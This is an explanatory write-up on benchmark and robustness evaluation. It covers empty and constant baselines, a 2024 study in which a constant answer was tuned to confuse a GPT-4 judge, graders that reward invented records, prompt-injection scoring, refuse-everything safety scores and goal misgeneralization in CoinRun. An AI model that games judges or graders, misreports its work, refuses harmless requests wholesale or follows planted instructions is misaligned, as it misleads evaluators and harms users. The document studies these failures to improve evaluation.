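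| Submission | Original score | Match with the true records (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 0.987 | 1.0 |
| Invented records | 0.987 | 0.0 |
| No records | 0.648 | 0.0 |

F1 combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of true records that the agent found. The original program never compared the records with the truth. For "correctness", it compared the number of lines submitted with the number the agent said it had submitted. For "robustness", it gave credit for a log entry about retrying a failed download, even if the agent had recovered no data. In a separate test, correct records with a contradictory report lost 0.398.

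Comparing the records with the truth solved only part of the problem, because fixed code in the original setup handled the retries, duplicates and submission. Seven different models therefore submitted identical files and tied under both scoring methods. Once the models had to do this work themselves and the program checked their records, average scores for eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for two older open models.

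### The null models of 2024

Open-ended tasks such as "write a cover letter" have no single correct answer, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a judge would reward a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the prompt.

The study used three popular benchmarks, all with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, and for each one the judge picks the better of two answers, one from the tested model and one from a reference model. Its length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for judges' tendency to favour longer answers. Arena-Hard-Auto makes similar comparisons on 500 instructions. MT-Bench has 80 instructions, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

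| Benchmark | Best verified model before October 2024 | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 57.5% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.96 | 9.55 |

Zheng and colleagues first tried ordinary constant answers, including some with praise for their own quality or instructions for the judge to choose them. These won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, so an honest baseline that ignores the questions scores close to zero on that benchmark. The results above therefore don't mean that the questions were easy enough to answer without reading them.

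The winning text was laid out to make the judge confuse the answer with the judge's own instructions. A handwritten version had a 76.8% win rate on AlpacaEval. Zheng and colleagues then improved it by automated trial and error on a different, public set of questions and adapted it to each benchmark's format, without needing to see the test questions.

A correction for one way of gaming a score can reward another. The constant answer was short, so adjusting for length raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

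Two obvious defences also failed. One was to keep the judge's instructions secret and publish only paraphrases. With a smaller open model as the judge, text tuned on the paraphrases still had a 92.1% win rate under the secret originals. The other was to filter out answers to which a language model assigns low probability, since text produced by automated search often looks like gibberish, but the handwritten version passed this filter.

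Benchmark designers have since paid more attention to this weakness. The checklist that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025 requires language-model judges to resist manipulation, and WebArena failed that item. Many agent benchmarks reduce the risk by checking results instead of prose. Of nine benchmarks that Zhang, Motaali and colleagues classified, six mainly check the outcome, such as a final answer or the state of a database, and only one relies mainly on a language-model judge. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle in software that writes graders automatically. If the database and the agent's messages disagree, the database takes precedence, because an agent can say it cancelled a booking when it didn't.

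The 2024 percentages come from one old judge and a few open models. None of these results shows how a current judge would respond to a similar attack, so anyone who relies on a newer judge has to test it.

### Refusing everything

Safety tests are especially easy for an empty policy, because many count only the harm a model does. Suppose a test scores a model by the share of 100 harmful requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 100% and ranks above one that refuses 95 of those requests and answers ordinary questions well.

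The remedy is to also measure over-refusal, which is how often the model refuses harmless requests. XSTest, a prompt set from 2023, has 250 harmless questions, many of which sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also has 200 harmful questions with similar wording. It is close to a change test because small differences in wording change the correct action. A model that always refuses fails all the harmless questions, and one that always complies fails the harmful ones.

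The τ-bench airline tasks can serve as a similar pair if the evaluator reports separate scores for tasks that require a database change and tasks that don't. The do-nothing agent passes none of the tasks that require a change, so its entire 38% comes from the others. The combined score alone would hide this failure, because a mediocre agent could also score 38%.

Tests of resistance to malicious instructions have a similar flaw. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that the agent will read, such as an email that tells it to forward the user's files. The usual score is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. For that to happen, the agent has to follow the instruction and also be able to carry it out:

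attack success = share of planted instructions followed × share of those carried out successfully

An agent can therefore get a good score by being incompetent, as in this made-up example.

| Agent | Follows the planted instruction | Succeeds when it tries | Attack success | User's own tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 30% | 90% | 27% | 85% |
| Weak | 90% | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| Does nothing | 0% | n/a | 0% | 0% |

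The weak agent looks safer than the capable one when judged only by attack success, but it tries to follow attackers' instructions three times as often. If its next version used its tools better and still tried to follow those instructions as often, its attack success could rise to about 80%.

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, reports how often attacks succeed, along with the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes with and without an attack. Its creators found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked. An evaluator can check for this by having the user openly request the same action. If the agent can't forward files when its user asks, its failure to forward them for an attacker isn't evidence that it resists attacks.

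The user's tasks also have to depend on the material that carries the attack. An agent that never opens email is immune to attacks planted in email, and its score would not suffer if all its tasks concerned a calendar. The masked runner described earlier was nearly immune to its adversary for the same reason, and only the games against a normal blocker showed that masking hurt its play.

### Running and publishing the empty baselines

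Few benchmark designers report these scores. Zhu and colleagues checked whether ten well-known agent benchmarks reported results from a trivial agent, and gave credit only to GAIA. It had reported results from a search engine, whose output, unlike an empty or constant answer, depends on the question.

A small set of empty agents would have caught all the faults above except the deliberate attack on a judge.

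| Baseline agent | Fault it exposes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stops immediately and submits nothing | Credit for inaction or for an invalid submission | τ-bench airline tasks, WildClawBench |
| Submits a correctly formatted file with no content | Credit for format and paperwork | ComtradeBench |
| Prints all the data it can reach | Searching for an answer anywhere in the output | τ-bench tasks that require a short text |
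| Gives the same refusal every time | Counting harm and ignoring usefulness | Tests made up only of harmful requests |
| Gives the same ordinary, irrelevant answer every time | A judge that rewards tone or length | The under-1% baseline on AlpacaEval |

When a language model is the judge, the evaluator should also try constant answers designed to confuse the judge, and report those results separately. Those results measure how easily the judge can be fooled, while ordinary constant answers measure how much of the test a model can pass without reading the questions.

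One run of each agent is enough if the grading is deterministic. If a language model judges the answers, the evaluator should repeat the grading, because the judge may score the same answer differently each time. The check takes little computation, and Zhang, Motaali and colleagues audited three benchmarks in seconds without calling a language model. It matters more if developers will also use the benchmark as a training reward, because training can collapse to a constant answer, and some GPU-programming tasks accept constant answers as correct.

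The results should be published as a list of the tasks that each empty agent passes. Anyone can then see which of a real agent's passes an empty agent also gets. With this list and GPT-5's results per task, one could quickly count how many of its 15 airline passes required it to do anything. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* points out that the March 2026 release changed some tasks without changing their identifiers, so the list needs updating with every release.

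When an empty agent passes a task, the right response depends on the reason:

- **Inaction is the correct outcome.** Keep the task, but require some evidence that the agent found out why. The grader could check that it looked up the booking before refusing. Another option is to add a twin task in which the ticket is refundable, and give credit only if the agent gets both right. The twin is often the better choice, because it needs no judgement about the agent's wording and doesn't penalise an agent that reached the right decision by an unexpected route.
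- **The grader accepts an invalid or empty submission.** Repair the grader so that it checks validity first and gives no score to a submission that fails.
- **The required answer is too easy to include by accident.** Ask for a longer or more specific answer, and reject replies that list every possibility.
- **The answer key is wrong.** Correct it, or drop the task if the instructions are too ambiguous to have one right answer.

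A repaired grader should be tested on good work as well as empty work, since a grader that rejects everything would also keep empty agents from scoring. For each τ²-bench task, Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried a real agent's run, the same run without its last change to the database, and an empty run. They also checked that the grader accepted the reference solution, and they excluded wrong attempts that the grader accepted. Removing only the last change is useful because the result looks like real work but is still wrong.

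Dropping tasks also makes comparisons between agents less reliable. The cleaned airline set has 26 tasks, so each one is worth almost four percentage points, and a two-task difference between agents could easily be luck. If a task can't be repaired soon, the maintainers can leave it out of the headline score and keep reporting it separately, along with the names of the empty agents that pass it.

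## Choosing a robustness score that a constant policy cannot win

Running an empty agent shows how many points a benchmark awards for doing nothing. A robustness test can also go wrong later, when the evaluator combines results from clean and disturbed conditions into one score. Several common ways of combining them rank a constant policy first even when the benchmark itself is sound.

### What four common scores give "always left"

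The simplest robustness score is the drop, which is the clean score minus the disturbed score. Evaluators also use the share of its clean score that a policy retains, its worst score across a set of conditions, and the largest disturbance it can take without losing more than a chosen amount. The table applies all four to the parcel robot when 80% of parcels belong on the left.

| Score | Label reader | "Always left" |
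|---|---|---|
| Drop under mild blur | 10 points | 0 points |
| Drop under heavy blur | 25 points | 0 points |
| Share retained under mild blur | 89% | 100% |
| Share retained under heavy blur | 74% | 100% |
| Worst accuracy across clean, mild and heavy | 70% | 80% |
| Largest rise in misread labels that costs at most 10 points | 10 percentage points | Any rise |

"Always left" wins every row, including the rows for mild blur, where it misdirects 20 parcels in 100 and the reader misdirects 15.

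The drop and the retained share compare a policy only with its own performance on clean inputs, so a policy can improve both scores by getting worse on those inputs. If the reader misread 15% of labels with or without mild blur, its drop would fall from 10 points to zero, even though it would sort blurred parcels no better than before.

The worst-case score doesn't have this defect, because it counts how many parcels reach the correct chute. Its result depends on which conditions the evaluator includes. With only the clean camera and mild blur, the reader scores 85% and "always left" scores 80%. Adding heavy blur lowers the reader's worst score to 70% and puts "always left" ahead, which is the better policy in that condition. Adding the half-and-half stream puts the reader ahead again, because "always left" falls to 50% and the reader's worst score stays at 70%.

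Some worst-case tests replace random blur with an adversary that picks the most harmful disturbance within a size limit. If the limit lets the adversary make any label look like any other, the reader scores 0% and "always left" scores 80%. No policy can guarantee more than 80% in that test, so a policy can get the best guaranteed score without reading labels.

Tolerance scores favour constant policies most strongly. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, define a policy's robust radius at a state as the distance to the nearest state where the policy would choose a different action. A constant policy has no such state, so its radius is infinite. They look for the policy with the highest reward among those whose radius is at least ε everywhere, rather than ranking policies by radius.

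This keeps constant policies out only if some other policy meets the requirement. If every state can be reached from every other in steps shorter than ε, only constant policies meet it, because no step may change the action. Nie and colleagues use a less strict training method. It trains a network to copy a teacher policy on recorded states and counts stability only where the network already agrees with the teacher, so a stable wrong action earns no credit.

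*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far a sensor's probabilities can drift from the designer's model before a policy loses more than a set amount of value. This tolerance, δ, is the largest allowed change in any of those probabilities. The paper's algorithm checks δ = 1, the widest possible drift, and returns it if the loss is still within the limit. A constant policy loses nothing whatever the sensor does, so it would get δ = 1 even with a limit of zero. The parcel reader loses one point for each percentage point of extra misreading, so a 10-point limit gives it δ = 0.10.

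Examples from Kraske and colleagues show that a policy can reach δ = 1 without being constant. In RockSample, a standard problem where a rover uses a noisy sensor to choose rocks, a policy on a 5 × 5 grid got δ = 0.14 with a 5% limit and 0.71 with a 25% limit. It got 1 with a 45% limit, because even the worst sensor could reduce its value by only 35%. A cancer-testing policy reached δ = 1 once the limit was about 48 of its 98.5 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). They attribute this partly to the policy's structure, since it always waits several times before testing.

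Another comparison involves two factory inspection policies, one designed for a machine with 99% accuracy and one for a machine with about 90%. Each initially passes about one faulty part in 100 on its own machine, but the policy designed for the worse machine tolerates much more measurement error. Comparing only policies that start at the same level of performance makes a tolerance score far more informative and usually excludes constant policies. Here, however, the score counts only the faulty parts a policy accepts, so a policy that rejected every part would have a perfect score and δ = 1.

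### Why constant policies have no robustness regret

Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* that the constant policy's advantage holds for every task and every kind of observation noise in their framework, not just for the depot.

They describe noise with a kernel T, where T(y | x) is the probability that the policy observes y when the true state is x. The policy π itself doesn't change, but the noise changes how it behaves. In state x, it now takes action u with probability

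⟨π,T⟩(x,u) = Σ_y T(y | x) π(y,u)

This is the disturbed policy. It averages what π would do in each state that it might observe, weighted by the probability of observing that state. If J is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, then the robustness regret is

ρ(π,T) = J(π) − J(⟨π,T⟩)

In the depot, this is just the drop. A policy with zero regret is "maximally robust" against T.

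If a policy is constant, so that π(y,u) = c(u) for every y, then ⟨π,T⟩(x,u) = Σ_y T(y | x) c(u) = c(u), because the probabilities T(y | x) add up to one. The disturbed policy is therefore the same as the original and earns the same reward.

Constant policies are the smallest of four nested sets:

constant policies ⊆ fixed points of T ⊆ policies with zero noise disadvantage ⊆ maximally robust policies

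A fixed point is a policy whose behaviour the noise doesn't alter, so that ⟨π,T⟩ = π. Suppose smudges make the robot confuse house numbers but never towns, and all parcels for a town go down the same chute. A policy that chooses the chute by reading the town is then a fixed point, although it depends on the label. Unlike a constant policy, it would stop being a fixed point if the smudges made the robot confuse towns.

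Noise can also change a policy's actions without costing anything, for example if the robot swaps two chutes that lead to the same truck. Jarne Ornia and colleagues define the noise disadvantage as

D(x,T) = V(x) − the average of Q(x,u) over actions u chosen by ⟨π,T⟩ in state x

V(x) is the expected reward from following π without noise from state x, and Q(x,u) is the expected reward from taking action u first and then following π without noise. D is therefore the expected reward lost through one noisy decision. If D is zero in every state, noise at every step doesn't reduce the expected reward either. This is because the gap between a state's noiseless and noisy values then equals γ times the average gap at the next state, where γ is the discount on later rewards. The largest gap is therefore at most γ times itself, and since γ is less than one, it must be zero.

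Noise can hurt a policy in some states and help it in others, and these effects can cancel out. This can only happen with an imperfect policy, because noise can't help an optimal one. If noise helps more than it hurts, regret is negative. For example, if the parcel robot were wired backwards, it would send each parcel to the chute opposite the one on its label and score 5% with a clean camera. Mild blur would raise its score to 15%, giving a regret of −10. A ranking by regret would place this robot above "always left" and both above the working reader.

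The reward function also affects how much we can learn from zero regret. If every action earns the same reward, every policy is maximally robust. At the other extreme, Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that for some reward functions, only fixed points, which include constant policies, are maximally robust.

### Putting reward before robustness

Designers rarely know what noise a robot will encounter, so Jarne Ornia and colleagues train with artificial noise and push the policy towards a fixed point of that noise. They choose noise, such as random values added to the observation, whose only fixed points are constant policies. Constant policies are fixed points of every kind of noise, so a policy close to a constant policy is also close to a fixed point of the real noise.

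Pursued alone, this objective leads to a constant policy, however little reward that policy earns.

Their remedy is to put reward first. Among the policies whose reward is within a tolerance ε of the best, they look for the most robust:

minimise ρ(π,T) subject to J* − J(π) ≤ ε

J* is the best achievable reward without noise. This ordering is lexicographic, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only among words that share the first.

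Suppose the clean-camera reader, at 95%, is the best policy in the depot. A tolerance of five points admits only policies that score at least 90%, which excludes "always left". A tolerance of 15 points admits "always left", and no policy that loses accuracy under blur can then beat it on regret. Those 15 points are the value of observation with a clean camera. Every policy that ignores the input falls short of the best policy by at least the value of observation, so any smaller tolerance excludes them all. Choosing such a tolerance requires a good estimate of the blind baseline.

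Even a small tolerance can reward a policy for ignoring its input some of the time. A robot that reads the label on a random two thirds of parcels and sends the rest left scores 90% with a clean camera, just within the five-point tolerance, and 83.3% under mild blur. It loses 6.7 points, compared with 10 for a robot that reads every label, but it sorts fewer parcels correctly in both conditions.

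Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested their method on three small grid worlds in which an agent has to avoid lava or moving obstacles. They compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and SA-PPO, a version of PPO designed to resist adversarial changes to observations. They trained ten agents with each method and reported the median agent's reward. The tolerance was meant to keep the reward as close as possible to the best.

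| Task | Test condition | PPO | PPO with reward first, then robustness | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | No noise | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LavaGap | Uniform noise | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| LavaGap | Adversary | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| LavaCrossing | No noise | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LavaCrossing | Uniform noise | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| LavaCrossing | Adversary | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| DynamicObstacles | No noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
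| DynamicObstacles | Uniform noise | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| DynamicObstacles | Adversary | −0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The method greatly reduced the damage from uniform noise and lowered clean reward by at most 0.02. These agents had trained with the same uniform noise, but they also did well with Gaussian noise, scoring 0.95, 0.92 and 0.75. SA-PPO was better against the adversary in all three tasks.

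The table doesn't include a blind agent, so it doesn't show how much reward an agent could earn without its observations. The amount is probably small, since one wrong move in these tasks often ends the episode with no reward.

The researchers also tried pushing policies towards zero noise disadvantage instead of towards fixed points. The set of policies with zero noise disadvantage is larger and includes some that change their actions harmlessly, so this objective doesn't push as directly towards constant behaviour. With another learning algorithm, A2C, the new objective raised the reward under uniform noise in DynamicObstacles from 0.43 to 0.56 and kept more of the clean reward. In the two lava tasks, it did slightly worse under noise than the original objective. The researchers haven't proved that training with it converges.

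### Counting only answers that are correct and stable

The same problem arises for classifiers, which assign a label to an input such as a photograph. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced a widely used training method called TRADES, which splits a classifier's robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of wrong answers on unaltered inputs. *THAT* (2021), which builds on TRADES, describes boundary error as the probability that some input within a small distance of the original gets a different label. Boundary error should include only inputs that the classifier labels correctly before the change, so that no case is counted in both errors.

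A constant classifier gives every input the same label, so its boundary error is zero at any distance, and all its robust error is natural error. The table shows the split for the parcel robot, where one blurred photograph represents all the nearby inputs. The split is calculated on the assumption that the reader's errors on the two photographs are independent.

| Policy | Wrong on the clean photograph | Correct on the clean one, wrong on the blurred one | Correct on both |
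|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, mild blur | 5% | 14.25% | 80.75% |
| Reader, heavy blur | 5% | 28.5% | 66.5% |
| "Always left" | 20% | 0% | 80% |

An evaluator who reported only the middle column would again conclude that "always left" was perfectly robust. Adding the two kinds of error gives the reader 19.25% under mild blur and "always left" 20%, so the reader wins narrowly when both kinds have equal weight. TRADES lets the designer choose how strongly to penalise instability, and "always left" would win if the depot gave instability more than about 1.05 times the weight of natural error.

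The last column fixes this by counting a case only if the policy answers both the original and the altered input correctly. A constant policy then gets credit only for the cases where its one answer is correct, so its score can't exceed its ordinary accuracy.

This accuracy can still be high, as it is for "always left". The evaluator can lower it by scoring left-bound and right-bound parcels separately and averaging the two results. "Always left" then scores 50%, because it sorts all of one group correctly and none of the other. The reader still scores 80.75% and 66.5%, because its error rate is the same in both groups. The average gives right-bound parcels more weight than they have in the real stream, so it no longer predicts how many parcels the depot will sort correctly.

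Requiring stability across more versions of each input favours the constant policy again. If the robot had to sort a parcel correctly from ten separate clean photographs, with independent errors, the reader would succeed on only 60% of parcels (0.95¹⁰). "Always left" would still score 80%, or 50% with the two groups averaged. With 14 photographs, the reader falls below 50%, so it scores lower than "always left" even on the average. The do-nothing agent came out ahead for the same reason when τ-bench required repeated successes. Evaluators should therefore report how many versions they used and run the blind baseline through the same test.

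### Effective robustness

Another approach is to check whether a policy performs better under a distribution shift than others with the same clean performance. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, did this for 204 models trained to classify photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet benchmark. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both test sets, but they want to call the first more robust.

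They first plotted accuracy on the standard test set against accuracy on a shifted one for 78 models that had no special robustness training. For ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test set, the points fell almost exactly on a line (after rescaling both axes). This line gives β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

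effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

On ImageNet, effective robustness works well against constant classifiers. One that always answered "goldfish" would score 0.1% on both test sets, because each category has the same number of photographs. Its accuracy wouldn't drop, but its effective robustness couldn't exceed 0.1 points.

The depot's constant policy does much better, because its accuracy starts at 80%. Suppose ordinary label readers lose 10 points to mild blur whatever their clean accuracy, so that β(x) = x − 10. The 95% reader has an effective robustness of zero, as an ordinary model should. "Always left" is expected to fall to 70% but stays at 80%, so its effective robustness is +10. The line describes how label-reading policies respond to blur, so it doesn't apply to a policy that reaches the same clean accuracy without reading labels.

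Taori and colleagues note that a change to a model could raise its effective robustness while lowering both accuracies. They therefore add relative robustness, which is the new model's shifted accuracy minus that of the model it was derived from, and call an intervention useful only if both measures are positive. Replacing the parcel reader with "always left" gives a relative robustness of −5 points under mild blur and +10 under heavy blur, correctly showing that the replacement would help only under heavy blur.

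Real models can also score well on one measure and badly on the other. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist adversarial changes on sets of similar video frames, scoring each model on the frame it handled worst. On one set, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but for those with the common ResNet50 architecture, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points. They were more stable than expected for their accuracy, but the training had reduced their accuracy so much that the original model would have done better on the shifted frames.

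Effective robustness also needs a large set of comparison models, and their trend may not be a straight line. On ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that one ResNet50 model misclassified, the trend bends sharply at that model's accuracy. A robotics team with three policies can't estimate β reliably, but it can calculate relative robustness from two of them.

### The skill score

The most direct way to stop a constant policy from winning is to give it zero. The skill score does this by measuring performance from the blind baseline upwards:

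skill score = (policy's score − blind baseline) / (perfect score − blind baseline)

A policy gets 0 if it only matches the blind baseline, 1 if it is perfect and a negative score if ignoring the input would have been better. The evaluator should find the blind baseline separately for each condition. For the original stream, the baseline is 80% and a perfect score is 100%, so the reader's skill with a clean camera is (95 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 0.75.

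| Condition | Blind baseline | Reader's accuracy | Reader's skill | Skill of the best constant policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean camera, 80% belong left | 80% | 95% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Mild blur, 80% belong left | 80% | 85% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Heavy blur, 80% belong left | 80% | 70% | −0.50 | 0 |
| Clean camera, 50% belong left | 50% | 95% | 0.90 | 0 |
| Heavy blur, 50% belong left | 50% | 70% | 0.40 | 0 |

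Mild blur leaves the reader with 89% of its accuracy but only a third of its skill. Most of the retained accuracy came from parcels that any robot could have sorted by sending everything left, which is why the 89% looked reassuring.

The skill scores themselves are more useful than the retained share of skill, which has the same problem as drops. A policy whose skill is 0.02 with and without blur retains all of it, but is barely better than one that ignores the label. For a constant policy, the share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

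The skill score depends heavily on how good the blind baseline is. DrivoR, a planner that uses cameras, scored 93.7 on the NAVSIM driving benchmark. That same result gives a skill of 0.92 against a car that holds its velocity, 0.81 against the small camera-free network, 0.77 against DrivoR trained without cameras, and only 0.29 against the planner that remembers earlier drives. A researcher who wants a high skill score therefore has an incentive not to search hard for a good baseline.

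The skill score also becomes unstable when the baseline is close to perfect. Suppose 99% of parcels belonged on the left. The 95% reader would have a skill of −4, and each percentage point of accuracy would change skill by 1. If a reader were 99.5% accurate, a test on 1,000 parcels would measure its accuracy with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, or 0.2 units of skill. In the original stream, the same number of parcels measures the 95% reader's skill to within about 0.03. When skill scores are averaged across tasks, one task with a near-perfect baseline can outweigh all the others.

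Using the best achievable score as the ceiling instead of a perfect score would make this worse. Under heavy blur, the best achievable score in the original stream is 80%, the same as the baseline, so the skill score would be undefined.

A policy that uses its input can still have a skill of zero. If the reader misread 20% of labels, it would score 80% and have no skill, even though it used the label for every parcel. Out of 100 parcels, it would misdirect 16 left-bound ones and four right-bound ones, whereas "always left" would misdirect all 20 right-bound ones. To distinguish the two policies, the evaluator has to look at individual errors or change the labels.

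### What to report together

The most useful thing to publish is a table of plain scores for the policy and the best blind baseline in every condition, including the clean one. Readers can calculate the drop, the retained share, the worst case and the skill score from it. Most of the extra work is in training a good baseline. An evaluator who only has the resources to use a constant policy as the baseline should note this in the table.

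At least one test condition should make the constant answer correct less often, as the half-and-half stream does. This requires new test cases, and their mix may differ from the mix of cases in actual use. The evaluator should therefore report the score for this condition separately instead of averaging it with the rest.

The skill score makes tasks with different baselines easier to compare. It belongs beside the plain scores, with a margin of error and the baseline named. When the baseline is within a few points of perfect, it's better to leave out the skill score and report the number of errors each policy makes, which is easier to interpret.

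Correct-and-stable scores are worth adding when the same case can appear in several versions. They need at least twice as many test runs, and someone has to check that the alterations left the correct answer unchanged. Reporting scores separately for each correct answer, as well as overall, prevents good results on one common answer from hiding failures on the others.

The drop is still useful for a policy that clearly beats the blind baseline. The depot can use the reader's 10-point loss under mild blur to see how much it could gain by cleaning the lens. Comparing drops between policies is fair only if their clean scores are similar, which may leave few policies to compare.

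None of these scores replaces plain performance when choosing a policy. If the depot expects heavy blur every day and can't fix the camera, it should install "always left". It should also keep checking what share of parcels belongs on the left, because the robot's accuracy will depend entirely on that share.

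## Which inputs a trained policy is likely to ignore

A robot can have dozens of inputs, and training a good blind baseline for each would take too long, but the training data and the objective often show which inputs to test first. Even when the reward is sound, training favours using an input only if it raises the score beyond what the other inputs already achieve. For example, if box colour matched the correct chute for every parcel in the training data, the parcel robot that sorts by colour would score 100% in training, compared with 95% for the label reader. Using the label as well could not raise the robot's score.

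### Inputs that duplicate each other

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and was the only source of reward. When the researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

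In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with relocated coins. It collected 59.13% of the coins, while a script that only moved right and jumped at random collected 55.50%. Measured from that baseline, the agent's skill score is 0.08. Armstrong and colleagues think even this small advantage came from avoiding hazards, not from seeking coins.

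The agent's internals also suggest that it ignores the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that its critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave much higher estimates at the end of the level, and that adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, also trained agents on CoinRun and concluded that the agent's internal state doesn't seem to represent the coin at all.

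Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. If a policy that only runs right misses about 45% of those coins, as Armstrong and colleagues' script did, it loses less than 1% of its training reward by ignoring the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level coped with coins anywhere. How much variety training needs depends on the game, though. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large area.

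The data can show that two inputs are redundant without showing which one the policy will ignore. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly ignored shape. An evaluator who tested only its response to colour would not have discovered that.

The same thing happens on physical robots. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, sideways if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the demonstrations, a white background was associated with the sideways pull. The trained policy often pulled sideways whenever it saw white, causing the book on top to fall, and succeeded only 44% of the time. Identifying the demonstrations that caused this behavior and rebalancing the data raised the success rate to 84%. Similarly, robot benchmarks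 that keep objects in fixed positions can make the written instruction redundant.

Other remedies don't change the original training data. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) describes a plug-in for VLA models, which turn images and instructions into movements. In two such models, it reduced the performance lost to unfamiliar lighting, distracting objects and table textures. Armstrong and colleagues' method used unlabelled levels to form two guesses about the goal, and a person chose between them. Their agent then collected 71.70% of relocated coins, but the method is their company's proprietary product and they tested it only on CoinRun.

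### Habits of a settled policy

In the CoinRun experiment, the coin was redundant by design. A policy can also make an input redundant by always behaving in the same way. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

In the Frozen T-Maze, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of that colour at the far end. It gets +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. It can remember past observations, and at first it needs to remember the signal. Once it has settled on one path for green and another for purple, its location reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal without losing reward.

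The formal definition compares what the policy normally experiences with what would happen if someone intervened. Let Φ(s) be the features of state s that the policy keeps. A policy π confounds them if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same kind of difference appears in the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the reward for action a in the states that π visits with those features. The "do" on the right means setting the features by hand and considering every state that shares them, including ones that π never visits. In the maze, an agent that reaches the green goal by its usual path always gets +1. If someone put it there, it might get −1, because the signal could have been purple.

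Suau and colleagues tested this by adding a patch of ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other. With PPO, which learns only from its current policy's experience, performance on the icy maze rose at first and then fell as the agent settled into its routine. They also swapped the signal in the agent's memory at different stages of training. The swap strongly affected the agent's choice near the goals after 10,000 steps, but this effect had disappeared by 100,000 steps. Evidence that an early version of a policy uses an input therefore doesn't show that the final version does.

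A policy can also use time instead of observations. If every episode starts in the same place and nothing is random, then once the policy stops changing, its location depends only on the time step, so it can choose its actions from the time step alone. It is then an open-loop policy, like the memorised joystick moves that worked on Atari games.

More varied experience helped. DQN, which also learns from stored experience, coped with the ice when it kept its last 100,000 steps but did worse with only 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also worked in this maze, but failed in another where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door. *Breaking Habits* (2025) instead examines the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour.

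Suau and colleagues ran all their experiments in small grid worlds and leave open how common the problem is in realistic settings. An evaluator should treat their findings as a reason to test a policy off its usual path, not as a prediction that the policy will fail there.

### Copying the last action

In imitation learning, a policy learns to predict an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Some inputs predict the expert's action well without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian ahead. It predicts the recorded braking well, but on the road the light stays off until the network brakes.

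More information can make a policy worse. In an earlier driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite, adding the car's past path to the policy's inputs improved predictions on held-out recordings, but the car drove only about half as far and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4.

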